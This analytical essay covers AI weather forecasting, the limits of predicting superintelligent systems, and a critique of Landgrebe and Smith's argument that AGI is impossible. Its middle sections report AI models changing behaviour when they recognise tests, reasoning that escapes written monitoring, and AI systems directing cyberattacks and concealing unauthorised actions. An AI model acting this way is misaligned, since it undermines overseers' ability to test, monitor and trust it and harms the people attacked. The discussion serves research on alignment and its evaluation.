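Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on supercomputers. Newer learned models are neural networks that find patterns in decades of weather records, and once trained they run in minutes. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The company equates the extra day with roughly a decade of progress in meteorology. Learned models start from much the same estimate of today's atmosphere as conventional ones, so most of the gain comes from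 using structure in it that people had not used before.

Human forecasters had not been using all the available predictability either. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, DeepMind's forecasts of storm tracks were better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The two were about level on storm strength. In October, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

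Lowry told KJZZ that meteorologists don't know why these AI models get a forecast right or wrong, and that most of the people who build them are software engineers. So engineers have built a system that does an expert's job in a chaotic world without first writing down the patterns it relies on. But Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that physics-based models supplied the baseline on which developers trained the AI ones.

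The atmosphere is still sensitive to small differences in starting conditions, and forecasters make use of this. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) describes how they run the DeepMind model many times from slightly different conditions. They can trust the forecast if the simulated storms stay close together, but not if the storms spread out. The Straits Times reports 1,000 scenarios per storm. If 150 of those cross a town, its officials can plan for a 15 per cent risk, which is much more useful than a single predicted track that misses the town. About three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in 2025, the model gave forecasters unusually high confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly, and it arrived as a Category 5, the most severe class.

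The forecasts are still unsteady. Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track was the most accurate overall but swung back and forth, while the official forecast moved gradually east. Lowry explains that the National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials deciding whether to evacuate an island can't easily use a forecast that changes every six hours.

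Forecasts also fail for reasons other than chaos. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to a Category 5 hurricane within 24 hours. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, attributes the difficulty of predicting such changes largely to missing data. Much of a storm's development happens over open ocean, where instruments are sparse, and satellites cannot scan the full three-dimensional structure of every hurricane. A failed forecast therefore does not prove that the event was unpredictable.

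### A month ahead, in hindsight

The usual estimate puts the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about two weeks. The figure goes back to a 1966 study in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged that estimate using GraphCast, an earlier learned model from DeepMind.

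They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, ran GraphCast forward from the best available record of the atmosphere at each one, and compared the results with the actual weather. They then used gradient descent to adjust the starting state instead of the network's weights. The final changes were about as large as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, yet they cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86 per cent, and never by less than 77 per cent. An 86 per cent cut leaves the typical error at a little over a third of its original size. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33.

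This is a hindcast. Vonich and Hakim had to know the following month's weather to find the right starting state, and they say nobody yet knows how to find it in real time.

GraphCast is also chaotic. The difference between two runs from almost identical starting states doubled about once a day. At that rate, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately adds only about 3.3 days to a forecast. The computer's arithmetic also had to be precise enough to capture small differences. With ordinary single-precision numbers, adjusting the starting state over more than 14 days brought little benefit because the necessary changes became too small to store, so the longer forecasts needed double precision.

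Sensitivity may also have made the result look better than it is. As with ISEE-3, small changes can have large effects, so some of the adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own errors instead of making the starting state more accurate. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design. At four days the error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast, and some individual forecasts got worse. They conclude that the adjustments partly corrected the starting state and partly compensated for GraphCast's errors.

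Even so, the experiment weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small-scale weather, which grow fastest, may have only a weak effect on large-scale patterns. If they are right, a better forecaster could gain another week or two, but still couldn't forecast next year's storms.

### Knowing who will win

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considered the reverse question of whether people can predict machines. He claimed that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any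 person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof doesn't use chaos, so it would also apply to an orderly machine. It shows at most that nobody can predict every decision, which is less than its wording suggests. A beginner can often predict what a far stronger chess program will do when its opponent leaves the queen undefended. The proof also assumes that people make predictions unaided, but someone with a second copy of the program can run it on the same position and see the move without being good at chess.

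Yampolskiy accepts that people can make statistical predictions that are better than guesses. His example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its developers did not know which moves it would make. They could predict only that it would try to win, and it did win.

Yudkowsky, who had argued with Loosemore about designing friendly AI, posed the puzzle more sharply in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*. He couldn't predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. His best guess was the strongest move he could find. But he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster, whom he called Mr. G, so it is not obvious what someone who believes that Kasparov is the better player expects to see. The answer is that they expect Kasparov to beat Mr. G.

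Chess ratings turn this into numbers. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, the stronger player's expected score under the Elo system is 0.76 with a rating lead of 200 points, 0.91 with 400 and 0.99 with 800. A spectator who doesn't know how the pieces move can work it out from past results.

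The outcome is easier to predict than the moves because Kasparov looks for a new way to win when his opponent does something unexpected. A pinball can't correct its course. In general, knowing a capable agent's goal can help a forecaster more than knowing its next step.

Yampolskiy cites a similar result for simpler systems. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found that they could predict some computationally irreducible cellular automata by ignoring small-scale details and describing only the larger pattern.

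### When outcomes are predictable enough

Predicting the outcome is reassuring only if the outcome is good. Mr. G can also predict that he will lose the game. If developers are wrong about what a machine is trying to do, its competence makes a bad outcome more likely, because it will work around whatever they do to stop it.

How an AI achieves a goal can matter as much as whether it achieves it. In chess, any legal sequence of moves that ends in checkmate is fine. Outside games, as Yampolskiy points out, there are countless ways to reach any desirable state, and most of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects. A hospital manager who asks an AI to shorten waiting lists can predict that the lists will get shorter, but also needs to know whether the AI will do it by treating patients or by deleting their names.

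The forecast also has to rest on relevant evidence. Kasparov's rating came from many games played under the same rules as his next one. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI in situations it has never encountered. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company cannot place a model in every possible environment, so it relies on tests and observations in narrower settings. The paper calls how well these results carry over to unfamiliar situations a central research question. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend.

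Even perfect tests would leave some risk. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 realistic tests and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of that result would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5 per cent. The developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that, but not that it is zero. A service that handles a million tasks a day could still fail 300 times a day, which might be acceptable for restaurant recommendations but not for instructions to a power grid.

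The tests are also imperfect because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In one study, the models that thought most about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI expected such changes to make models look better than they are. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so it remained useful for ranking them but was less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

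Developers would worry less about this if training reliably produced the character they wanted. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's Claude models. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team once aimed mainly to understand fully how the networks work, but it now gives priority to finding the causes of particular kinds of misbehaviour and catching it as it happens.

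Training sometimes carries over to new situations. Anthropic found in May 2026 that showing a model examples of good behaviour was often not enough, but teaching it why some actions are better than others had wider effects. Fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably improved Claude's conduct in tests that looked nothing like the stories. This is encouraging, but the researchers learned which kinds of training carry over by trying them, as Loosemore would have expected.

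These difficulties make it hard to forecast what a system will do, but companies have built and sold the systems anyway. Guaranteeing that something will never happen is harder still. Yampolskiy concluded in 2019 that people can make AI safer but never 100 per cent safe. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he added that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He also quoted Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

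Yampolskiy's proof does not support a conclusion that strong. A person who can't predict every decision of a machine may still be able to prove that it will never make certain decisions. Rice's theorem, which he also cites, doesn't rule out such proofs, and one exists for the seL4 kernel. The main difficulty is stating precisely what must not happen. The seL4 team had a precise statement, but nobody has written one for "does not harm people".

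Engineers can specify precisely which files, machines and accounts a program can reach, and they can enforce these limits without predicting the program's behavior. Yampolskiy regards such confinement as a temporary measure at best for a superintelligence. It already has to withstand attempts to get around it. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

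## From 2022: Landgrebe and Smith's case that a mind cannot be modelled

Yampolskiy assumed that somebody could build a machine more intelligent than any person and asked what people could predict about it. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine even as intelligent as a crow. Their 2019 argument was about conversation and their 2021 argument was about insects, but the book's central argument is about the brain. In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium in which critics examined the book and Landgrebe and Smith replied. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument unchanged.

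### Five premises

In the book's own simplified form, the argument has five premises:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such a thing is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and central nervous system.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that lets them predict its behaviour.
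4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith therefore conclude that nobody can emulate the system, so AGI is impossible. They add that a runaway process in which AIs design ever more intelligent AIs is also impossible, because it would need an AGI to start.

The argument is valid, but it uses only half of the book's definition of AGI. By that definition, an AI is an AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds a human's, or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. A machine that coped by different means would therefore be an AGI, so Landgrebe and Smith have to rule out all such means to show that emulating the nervous system is the only way to build one.

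Much of Landgrebe and Smith's case depends on what emulation means. Rapaport distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means getting the same results, from emulating it, which means getting them in the same way. Two programs can sort a list into the same order using quite different steps. The book's definition of emulation mentions only imitating behaviour, and on that reading a program could emulate a thinker without copying how a brain works. If emulation does mean copying the brain's workings, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that nothing built differently could be intelligent. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who pointed out that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers.

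Landgrebe and Smith base their definition of intelligence closely on human intelligence because they think looser definitions include too much. In 2019 they criticised two AGI researchers for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. They said a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons would be intelligent by that standard, because it can reproduce in a compost heap.

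The same worm is good evidence for their claim about modelling. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review on Astral Codex Ten, notes that biologists have mapped all the connections between its neurons and still cannot model its behaviour. But the map doesn't give the strength of each connection, so the failure may come from missing measurements rather than a limit on mathematics.

### Impossible in what sense?

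Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution, as Turing's proof rules out a general method for the halting problem. They say they mainly mean the mathematical kind. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

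Both comparisons overstate the book's argument. The conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including designs that nobody has thought of yet, and Turing's proof rules out every method that anyone could propose. Rapaport points out that the book contains no proof like this. It examines the known types of mathematical model and argues that each fails, which shows at most that nobody knows how to model a brain today. Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but they argue that leading figures have ruled out the discovery needed here, naming the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that the necessary revolution in mathematics would have to be greater than the invention of the calculus. That may be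 so, but nobody could have described the calculus before Newton and Leibniz either, so being unable to describe the new mathematics today doesn't show that it is impossible.

Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds the book's claim about known mathematics very convincing but the word "never" too strong. He thinks mental processes may follow mathematics that nobody has discovered yet.

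Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 that human mathematical skill has limits that are almost certainly biological. They said people can describe and predict regularities, but no mathematical model can capture irregularities. This differs from the book's claim. A biological limit on human mathematicians would not stop a search procedure or a machine from finding a model that no person could write down. Training already produces networks with billions of weights that nobody derived, and an AI system has proved a result about the Navier-Stokes equations that human mathematicians had failed to settle. Mathematical models can also capture some irregularities, since a computer can imitate Turing's erratic differential analyser from a few probabilities.

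### The seven properties

Landgrebe and Smith's case that brains cannot be modelled rests on their definition of a complex system. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Simon (2024) sets out the seven properties in that definition. Several of them concern a system's phase space, the set of all states it could be in.

1. A complex system evolves. Parts come and go, and new kinds of part and new kinds of behaviour can appear. A child who learns to swim gains a way of moving that a list of the child's earlier movements had no place for.
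2. Its parts interact according to what they are. To work out how planets pull on one another, an astronomer only needs their masses and how they are moving. In a living cell, one molecule supplies a phosphate group, a second transfers it, and a third starts to behave differently once it has received it.
3. Several basic physical forces act in it together, which the authors call force overlay. There are four of these forces: gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces.
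4. It is non-ergodic, so watching it for a long time doesn't reveal how it behaves across all its possible states. A ball that has rolled into one of two valleys stays there, and an observer learns nothing about the other valley.
5. It is driven, which means that energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium. A hurricane runs on heat from warm sea water.
6. It depends on its context. Landgrebe and Smith gave the example in 2021 of a housefly, which behaves erratically once it gets caught behind a window pane.
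7. It is chaotic, as the weather is.

A logic system, by contrast, has a fixed phase space, is ergodic in its main functions and works in much the same way wherever it is. The 2021 paper gives the solar system as an example. Moving the whole system a few light weeks closer to Alpha Centauri would not change how the planets orbit the Sun.

None of the seven properties alone makes a system unpredictable. Anyone can predict that the ball will stay in its valley. A refrigerator is driven, since it would warm to room temperature without electricity, but its designers know how cold it will get. In a steel bridge, electromagnetic forces in the metal resist gravity and the strong force holds each atomic nucleus together, but engineers can calculate the load the bridge can carry. The difficulty must come from many of these properties occurring together, in a strong form, in the aspects of the system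 that matter.

### The solar system and the one-property rule

In a 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that having any one of the properties of complex systems is enough to make a system complex, and that logic systems have none of these properties. They allowed that some natural systems, such as the solar system under gravity, are close enough to logic systems that people can treat them as such.

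The solar system is chaotic. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that small differences in the orbits of the inner planets grow by a factor of e about every five million years. The formula for the predictability horizon then gives about 94 million years for an error of one kilometre in the Earth's position to reach 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, since the natural logarithm of 150 million is 18.8. The solar system is therefore complex by the one-property rule, even though it is highly predictable in practice. Simon points out that NASA has hit an asteroid 160 metres across from seven million miles away and knocked it off course.

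Landgrebe and Smith could sensibly avoid this problem by classifying a system only with respect to a particular job. They already treat the steam engine this way, counting it as a logic system only in its main function. Phones and laptops use up energy as driven systems do, but according to the 2021 paper this rarely matters to their main function. A nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control.

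This saves the classification but greatly weakens the argument. If a chaotic or driven system can still be predictable enough for a given job, showing that the brain has all seven properties doesn't show that nobody can model it well enough for the job of thinking. That needs a separate argument. Landgrebe and Smith believe thinking can't be separated from the rest of what a brain does, but their list of properties doesn't support that view.

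### How good a model has to be

Landgrebe and Smith call a model synoptic if engineers can use it to build a system or part of one, or to emulate its behaviour. They call it adequate if it meets a stated set of requirements. An adequate model may be almost exact, with errors no experiment could detect, or it may be rough, with errors that don't stop it from meeting the requirements. A hurricane model can be adequate for deciding which towns to evacuate but not for predicting which houses will lose their roofs.

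Rapaport reads the book as requiring perfection, and objects that approximation may be enough. A hot-air balloonist doesn't need a description of every atom of gas in the balloon. People also get by with partial models, and he suspects an agent that tried to take in everything couldn't act. He compares the book's argument to saying that we can't get to the Moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

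Landgrebe and Smith replied that perfection plays no part in their argument, and their definition of adequacy supports this. They argue that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. They say that neither they nor anyone else can explain how a foraging parrot solves a problem it has never met at the first attempt. They told Rapaport to consult a standard neuroscience textbook, whose 1,696 pages contain almost no mathematics.

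The reply is fair to the book, but it changes the kind of claim being made. If a rough model may be adequate, whether one meets the requirements is a factual question that people can settle only by trying. The fact that no one has explained the parrot is a good reason to expect difficulty. The textbook is weaker evidence, because mathematical models of brain tissue exist, including Nolte and colleagues' simulation of rat cortex.

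Rapaport also asked what turbulence, one of the book's main examples of something nobody can model, has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith answered that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence. That is wrong for a healthy brain. Whether flow in a tube becomes turbulent depends mainly on its Reynolds number, which is speed times diameter times density, divided by viscosity. Turbulence usually starts at around 2,000. In a capillary 0.008 millimetres wide, with blood moving at a millimetre a second, the number is about 0.002. In one of the brain's main arteries, 3 millimetres wide with blood moving at 60 centimetres a second, it is about 550. Even if the flow were turbulent, somebody modelling thought would probably need to know only how much oxygen reaches the neurons.

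### Does engineering need prediction?

The premise that engineers need a predictive model sounds like common sense. In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith had extended it to devices that people build by trial and error.

Schulz and Hastings question this view of engineering in *What is a machine?*. On their reading, Landgrebe and Smith count something as a machine only if its engineers know and intend its outputs and have a mathematical model that predicts them. Intelligence is unpredictable almost by definition, so no machine in this sense could have it. But somebody might still create an intelligent system that doesn't fit the definition.

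Landgrebe and Smith denied that their book contains any such clause. They said that machines do not always behave as intended, and that there must be some scheme for testing a machine, but it need not be mathematical. For example, they said there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car's tyres. Earlier in the same reply, however, they had written that engineers can build an artefact to given requirements only when they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. These claims conflict, because cars have to meet legal requirements for stopping distance. Either engineers can meet those requirements without a mathematical model of tyre friction, or such a model exists.

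In fact one does exist. Car engineers often use a formula developed by the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka:

F = D sin(C arctan(Bs − E(Bs − arctan(Bs))))

F is the friction force and s is the slip, which measures how much slower the wheel turns than it would if it rolled freely. Engineers test a tyre and choose B, C, D and E to fit the curve to the measurements. Nobody derived the formula from the physics of rubber. With typical values for a dry road, the force is about 36 per cent of the weight on the wheel at 2 per cent slip, 96 per cent at 10 per cent slip, and 91 per cent when the wheel locks, which is why anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning.

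Landgrebe and Smith could refuse to call this a model because it is only a curve fitted to data. But then engineers build safe cars without a model, so the premise is false. If they accept it as a model, engineers can also get a model by training a neural network, so the premise rules out intelligent machines only if no training data could be good enough.

Landgrebe has described engineers working this way. He called AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, an achievement at the very apex of human culture. He also likened designing such networks to alchemy, because people try different data and structures until something works. Landgrebe and Smith also grant that people can create intelligence without any mathematics, by having children. Their premise therefore restricts only engineering in their own strict sense, and would not apply to an inventor who stumbled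 on an intelligent machine.

Saba makes a similar point with programs that rewrite themselves while they run. Anybody can write such a program, but no mathematical model can predict in general what it will do. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests reading the whole book as an argument that formal guarantees of safety will always be impossible for intelligent systems, not that nobody can build such systems. This reading fits the evidence better than the book's own conclusion, though "always" is also too strong, since the seL4 kernel's guarantees hold whatever programs run on it.

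### Machines that evolve

Evolution produced intelligence without a model, so a machine that could evolve might do the same. Schulz and Hastings imagine a civilisation of beings not made of carbon compounds. Its engineers build tiny carbon-based machines that copy themselves, and some of these drift through space in frozen matter and reach the Earth, where they evolve into people. If that had happened, the descendants of machines would now rule the world. Schulz and Hastings think the story is highly improbable, but they only need it to be possible.

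They add that engineers already discuss self-replicating machines for use in space and regard unplanned evolution as a risk to prevent. Other researchers have grown about 800,000 human neurons in a dish and trained them to play the video game Pong, so it is becoming harder to distinguish artefacts from natural things.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that a machine always remains a machine. Its engineers use a model with a constant phase space, whereas evolving systems keep acquiring new variables. In 2021 they had made a related argument against Chalmers, who held that people should be able to produce what evolution produced. They said nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive, or how to imitate evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. They also thought evolution is more complex than the intelligence it produced, so anyone able to emulate evolution would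 not need to do so to produce intelligence.

The argument about phase space doesn't work, because whether a system's phase space changes depends on how one describes the system. A sealed box containing a fixed number of atoms has a phase space made up of the atoms' possible positions and velocities, and this never changes. If the box is large enough and has light shining into it, living things inside could still evolve, and a biologist describing the box by listing its species would have to keep adding to the list. Similarly, a computer's memory has a fixed number of possible states, yet new programs with their own variables can keep appearing in it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that everything obeys the laws of physics, so they can't treat a fixed set of underlying states as an obstacle to novelty.

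People also don't need a model of evolution to make use of it. Farmers bred dogs and wheat long before anyone understood heredity, and Mitchell and colleagues evolved cellular automata that could determine which state most cells in a row were in. But these breeders wanted something they could recognise and select for in each generation. Schulz and Hastings accept that evolving intelligence might take a very long time. Their objection is therefore a sound reply to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it is of little use to anyone hoping to build one this century.

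### What coping requires

The 2021 paper used insect-level intelligence as its threshold. It adopted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's idea that an intelligent agent must be able to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith argued that no machine could do this among complex systems. For example, a self-driving car might meet a flock of birds flying low across the road just as a child runs out after a ball, a situation that no earlier data would include.

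Simon rebuilt this as an argument that brains are not computers, because people cope with some complex systems that defy adequate modelling, whereas a computer could cope with them only by modelling them adequately. He objects that "coping" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people would, then people don't cope. They pack both an umbrella and sun cream, lose money on shares and alienate their friends by accident. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, as people do, there is no reason to think that a computer needs adequate models to do it.

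Landgrebe and Smith answered that the argument is Simon's, not theirs, and agreed that it has the flaw their critic describes. They added that humans, unlike other animals, are not adapted to any particular environment, because human intelligence can turn to any subject.

Landgrebe and Smith could have given Simon a better answer. His point concerns what an agent must know to act, whereas their 2021 paper concerns what an engineer must know to build one. A moth needs no theory of its surroundings because evolution has already shaped it to them, but engineers have to put the right responses into a machine somehow. This reply would avoid Simon's objection, but the argument about surroundings would then depend entirely on the premise about engineering, and a designer can give a machine rules of thumb, or let it learn some, without modelling every playground and street it will enter.

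### Complex systems inside computers

Landgrebe and Smith also make a shorter argument in the book. When a computer runs a model, the model becomes a process in that computer, and a computer is a logic system. They conclude that no program can adequately model a complex system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with what it represents. For example, a paper map of a river can be a good map even though it is dry.

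He also argues that computed systems can have the properties on the list. His examples are the Game of Life and the training of neural networks. Training has at least five of the seven properties.

| Property | What happens when a neural network trains |
|---|---|
| Evolves | Its weights keep changing |
| Interactions depend on the parts | Attention layers and other layers do different jobs |
| Non-ergodic | Training can settle on one set of weights and never try the others |
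| Depends on context | Attention makes the response to a word depend on the words around it |
| Chaotic | Near the boundary between two outcomes, a tiny change can decide which one training reaches |

Simon thinks that a simulated world could also be driven and contain several overlapping forces, judged by what happens inside the simulation. This is the least convincing part of his case, since Landgrebe and Smith mean physical forces and physical energy.

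Landgrebe and Smith answered that a logic system's output can only mimic some aspects of a complex system's output. They compare this to Penrose tiling, a pattern that never repeats even though people construct it with simple rules. In their view, similar output does not mean that anyone has created a complex system, and this applies to ChatGPT too.

This reply does not change what the table shows. If one property is enough to make a system complex, then a training run, which has five, is complex, and engineers carry out training runs every day to get networks that do what they want. If nothing that runs on a computer can count as complex, whatever its properties, then the seven properties do not distinguish the two kinds of system. The book's argument would then rest on the assumption that computers cannot be complex systems, which is what it set out to prove.

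### When resemblance is enough

Even if computers can only produce output that resembles a mind's, Landgrebe and Smith still have to explain why that is a failure. Simon grants for the sake of argument that nobody can model one particular brain well enough to predict its choices, just as nobody can say which houses a particular hurricane will hit. But a forecaster can still simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Like Chalmers, Simon distinguishes copying an individual from producing an example of a type, and building an AGI only requires the second. He notes that even an artificial neural network is practically impossible to copy exactly without knowing its weights. Landgrebe and Smith's 2024 reply did not address Simon's distinction.

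Simon also compares AGI to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. Musicians still used it to make hip-hop records. Anyone who claims that only a perfect copy of a drummer can make music would have to show that these records are not music, which seems hard to do.

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on what the original produces. A simulated storm produces no real rain, but a simulated calculator gives real answers. Rapaport argues that thinking is more like calculating, because it processes information. A proof is just as correct, and a diagnosis just as useful, if it comes from a logic system.

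Landgrebe and Smith's preferred definition of intelligence, from the philosopher Max Scheler, is also largely about behaviour. A living organism behaves intelligently if it responds suitably to a situation that is new to it and its species, and does so suddenly, without trial and error. Apart from the word "living", a test could show whether a machine meets this definition. Landgrebe and Smith say that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, fails because it can't solve problems it has not encountered before. But almost every game of Go soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, and AlphaGo plays those positions well. It can't play a different game, though. Their objection is therefore more useful as the claim that machines may do well in familiar kinds of situation and break down in new kinds, and researchers can measure how far that is true.

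Landgrebe and Smith also object that machines understand nothing and have no will, which no test of behaviour could settle. Simon had remarked that computers need not cope perfectly to outdo people at gaining power, just as people did not need to cope perfectly to outdo chimpanzees. They replied that seeking power requires a will, which computers can never have. This may be true of the inner life of machines, but it gives little reassurance about their conduct, since AI systems have already directed cyberattacks without anyone establishing whether they wanted to. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts Landgrebe and Smith's case against AGI but rejects the title of their book, because he thinks machines can seriously damage people's abilities without being intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that people lose skills to machines, and gave map-reading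 as an example.

### Conversation as a test

In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith say that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so by their own standard AI can be judged on its language ability. In 2019 they had given three reasons, which they called insurmountable, why no machine could learn to converse.

Landgrebe and Smith started from cases where machine learning works, such as spam filters. A filter can learn from millions of emails that people have already sorted, and then sort new ones that resemble them. They argued that conversation is different because it does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, because it varies too much for anyone to collect enough examples, and because much of its meaning is unspoken and can't be recovered from the words.

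The argument about mathematical conditions partly concerns the Markov property. A process has this property if its next step depends only on its present state, and a conversation lacks it because a reply may depend on something said an hour ago. But this difficulty disappears if the present state includes everything said so far. Language models take the whole conversation as input, within the limits of their memory, each time they produce a word. That input doesn't include the history that two friends share outside the conversation, so the problem of unspoken meaning remains.

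To show how much conversations vary, Landgrebe and Smith said in 2024 that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. If there are 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, four turns allow 10^12 conversations, several times the number of stars in the Milky Way, and nine turns allow 10^27. Nobody could collect them all, but children learn to talk without hearing them all. A learner doesn't need every case if the cases have some structure in common. For example, the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied learned to correctly add pairs of numbers that were missing from its training examples.

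In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith complained that chatbots still could not smoothly book a room or a flight, and wrote that long, spontaneous, humanlike conversation was impossible for machines. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after their book came out. By 2023 Astral Codex Ten's reviewer thought that language models had mastered syntax and were beginning to master meaning, but that their practical use of language in context was still in doubt. Landgrebe and Smith maintained in 2024 that nothing had changed. They classed ChatGPT as narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material, and said that it could not sustain a conversation that meets people's psychological needs.

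Landgrebe and Smith's second edition extends the argument to large language models and adds a discussion of practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something rather than knowing facts about it. It is fair to require practical skill of a general intelligence, since people do a great deal that they never write down. But the systems now called "narrow" cover nearly everything that people have written about, so anyone whose definition of general intelligence excludes them should specify which ability is missing.

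Fjelland repeats the book's example of an unspoken part of conversation, the pause before answering. Its proper length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's standing and feelings, and on whether they have just looked at their phone. No formula covers all of this. People learn to judge the pause by spending time with others, and they get it wrong quite often, so a machine that joins spoken conversations only has to be about as good as they are.

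## 2026: non-ergodicity and whether machines can learn from past data

Landgrebe and Smith have had to defend their argument now that machines converse, write programs and pass examinations. Their October 2026 paper keeps the conclusion and bases it mainly on non-ergodicity, one of the seven properties in their definition of a complex system. They argue that records of a non-ergodic process do not reliably predict what it will do next. If they are right, a machine that learns from past data will eventually fail in the human world, however much data its developers collect.

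### Averages over time and over possibilities

A system is ergodic if its long-run averages along one trajectory equal the averages over all possible states. Landgrebe and Smith take their formal definition from the mathematician George Birkhoff. Suppose a rule T moves each state to the next one, and every region of states has a probability that the rule leaves unchanged. A region is invariant if no trajectory ever enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant region has probability 0 or 1, which means that it does not divide into separate parts. Birkhoff proved in 1931 that for almost every starting state x of an ergodic system,

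(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → the average of f over all states

as n grows, where f is any measurable quantity with a finite average. A ball that settles in one of two valleys is non-ergodic because each valley is an invariant region with a probability between 0 and 1.

The doubling map is both chaotic and ergodic. From almost every starting value, the average of the numbers it produces approaches one half, which is also the average over the whole range. Somebody who watches one long run of it will therefore learn its statistics correctly, even though they can't forecast its path.

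A system can also be non-ergodic and perfectly predictable. In a shop full of stopped clocks, a clock that stopped at three o'clock will always show three o'clock, whatever the average over all the clocks, so the system fails Birkhoff's test. Yet anyone can forecast it. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need a further step to get from non-ergodicity to unpredictability.

Landgrebe and Smith's earlier definition, from 2021, was less careful. It called a system ergodic if it spends time in each region of its phase space in proportion to the region's volume, and they gave the pistons of a steam engine as an example. But a piston slows down at each end of its stroke. If it moves like a pendulum making small swings, it spends only about a third of its time in the middle half of the stroke. Birkhoff's definition avoids this problem because it compares time with the system's own probabilities, which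 need not be equal everywhere.

### A gamble that ruins the typical player

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. A player stakes some money and repeatedly flips a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the game appears to pay 5 per cent per round.

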